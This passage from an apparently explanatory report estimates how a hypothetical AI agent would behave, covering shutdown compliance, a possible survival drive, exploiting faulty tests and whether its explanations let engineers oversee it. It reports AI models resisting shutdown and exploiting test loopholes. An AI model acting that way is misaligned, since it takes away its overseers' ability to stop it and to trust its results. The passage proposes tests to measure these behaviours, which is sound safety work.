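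Forecasts of untested abilities are less certain the less those abilities resemble what was tested. Finding flaws in code uses much of the same knowledge as writing it, so the 90% estimate follows fairly directly from the agent's programming skill. The contract advice will probably be competent because the model read a lot of law in pretraining, and the programming results add little evidence for this. Beating every lawyer would require programming skill to carry over to law, or the company to have trained for both. A capability profile would make all three estimates more reliable.

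**Shutdown.** The 97% estimate is based on the maths test, in which resistance almost disappeared once the instructions were clear enough. It is slightly lower than most of those results because this agent has had more practice at finishing long jobs despite obstacles. At 97%, a company that shuts down 1,000 agents should expect about 30 refusals, which is too many for it to rely on compliance alone. The estimate for an unexplained notice is little better than a guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely stopped immediately in that situation, but the company may have trained its agent on this case.

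The 5% estimate for a survival drive is low because clear instructions and a finished task removed most of the resistance in earlier tests, but it could change quickly. Suppose an agent with such a drive would resist 60% of the time in the situation described in the table, and an agent without one would resist 5% of the time. One case of resistance would then raise the estimate from 5% to about 39%. If the agent complied, the estimate would fall to about 2%.

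The agent probably interprets requests well, since it learned from human writing and clients liked its work. But it may not be able to predict how a particular manager will take bad news, because it lacks the years of private information that the manager's friends have. It could also understand what a client wants without caring about it. The 60% for loopholes is low because reward training can favour the loophole as easily as the intended solution. The company could easily test this by giving the agent jobs with faulty tests and no apparent supervision, then counting how often it exploits the faults and how often it reports them.

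The last row of the table is a small version of Conitzer's problem. Researchers could give engineers one of the agent's programs, let half of them read the agent's explanation of it, and ask everyone to predict what the program will do with inputs they haven't seen. If the two groups predict equally badly, the engineers can't meaningfully approve the agent's work by reading its explanations.
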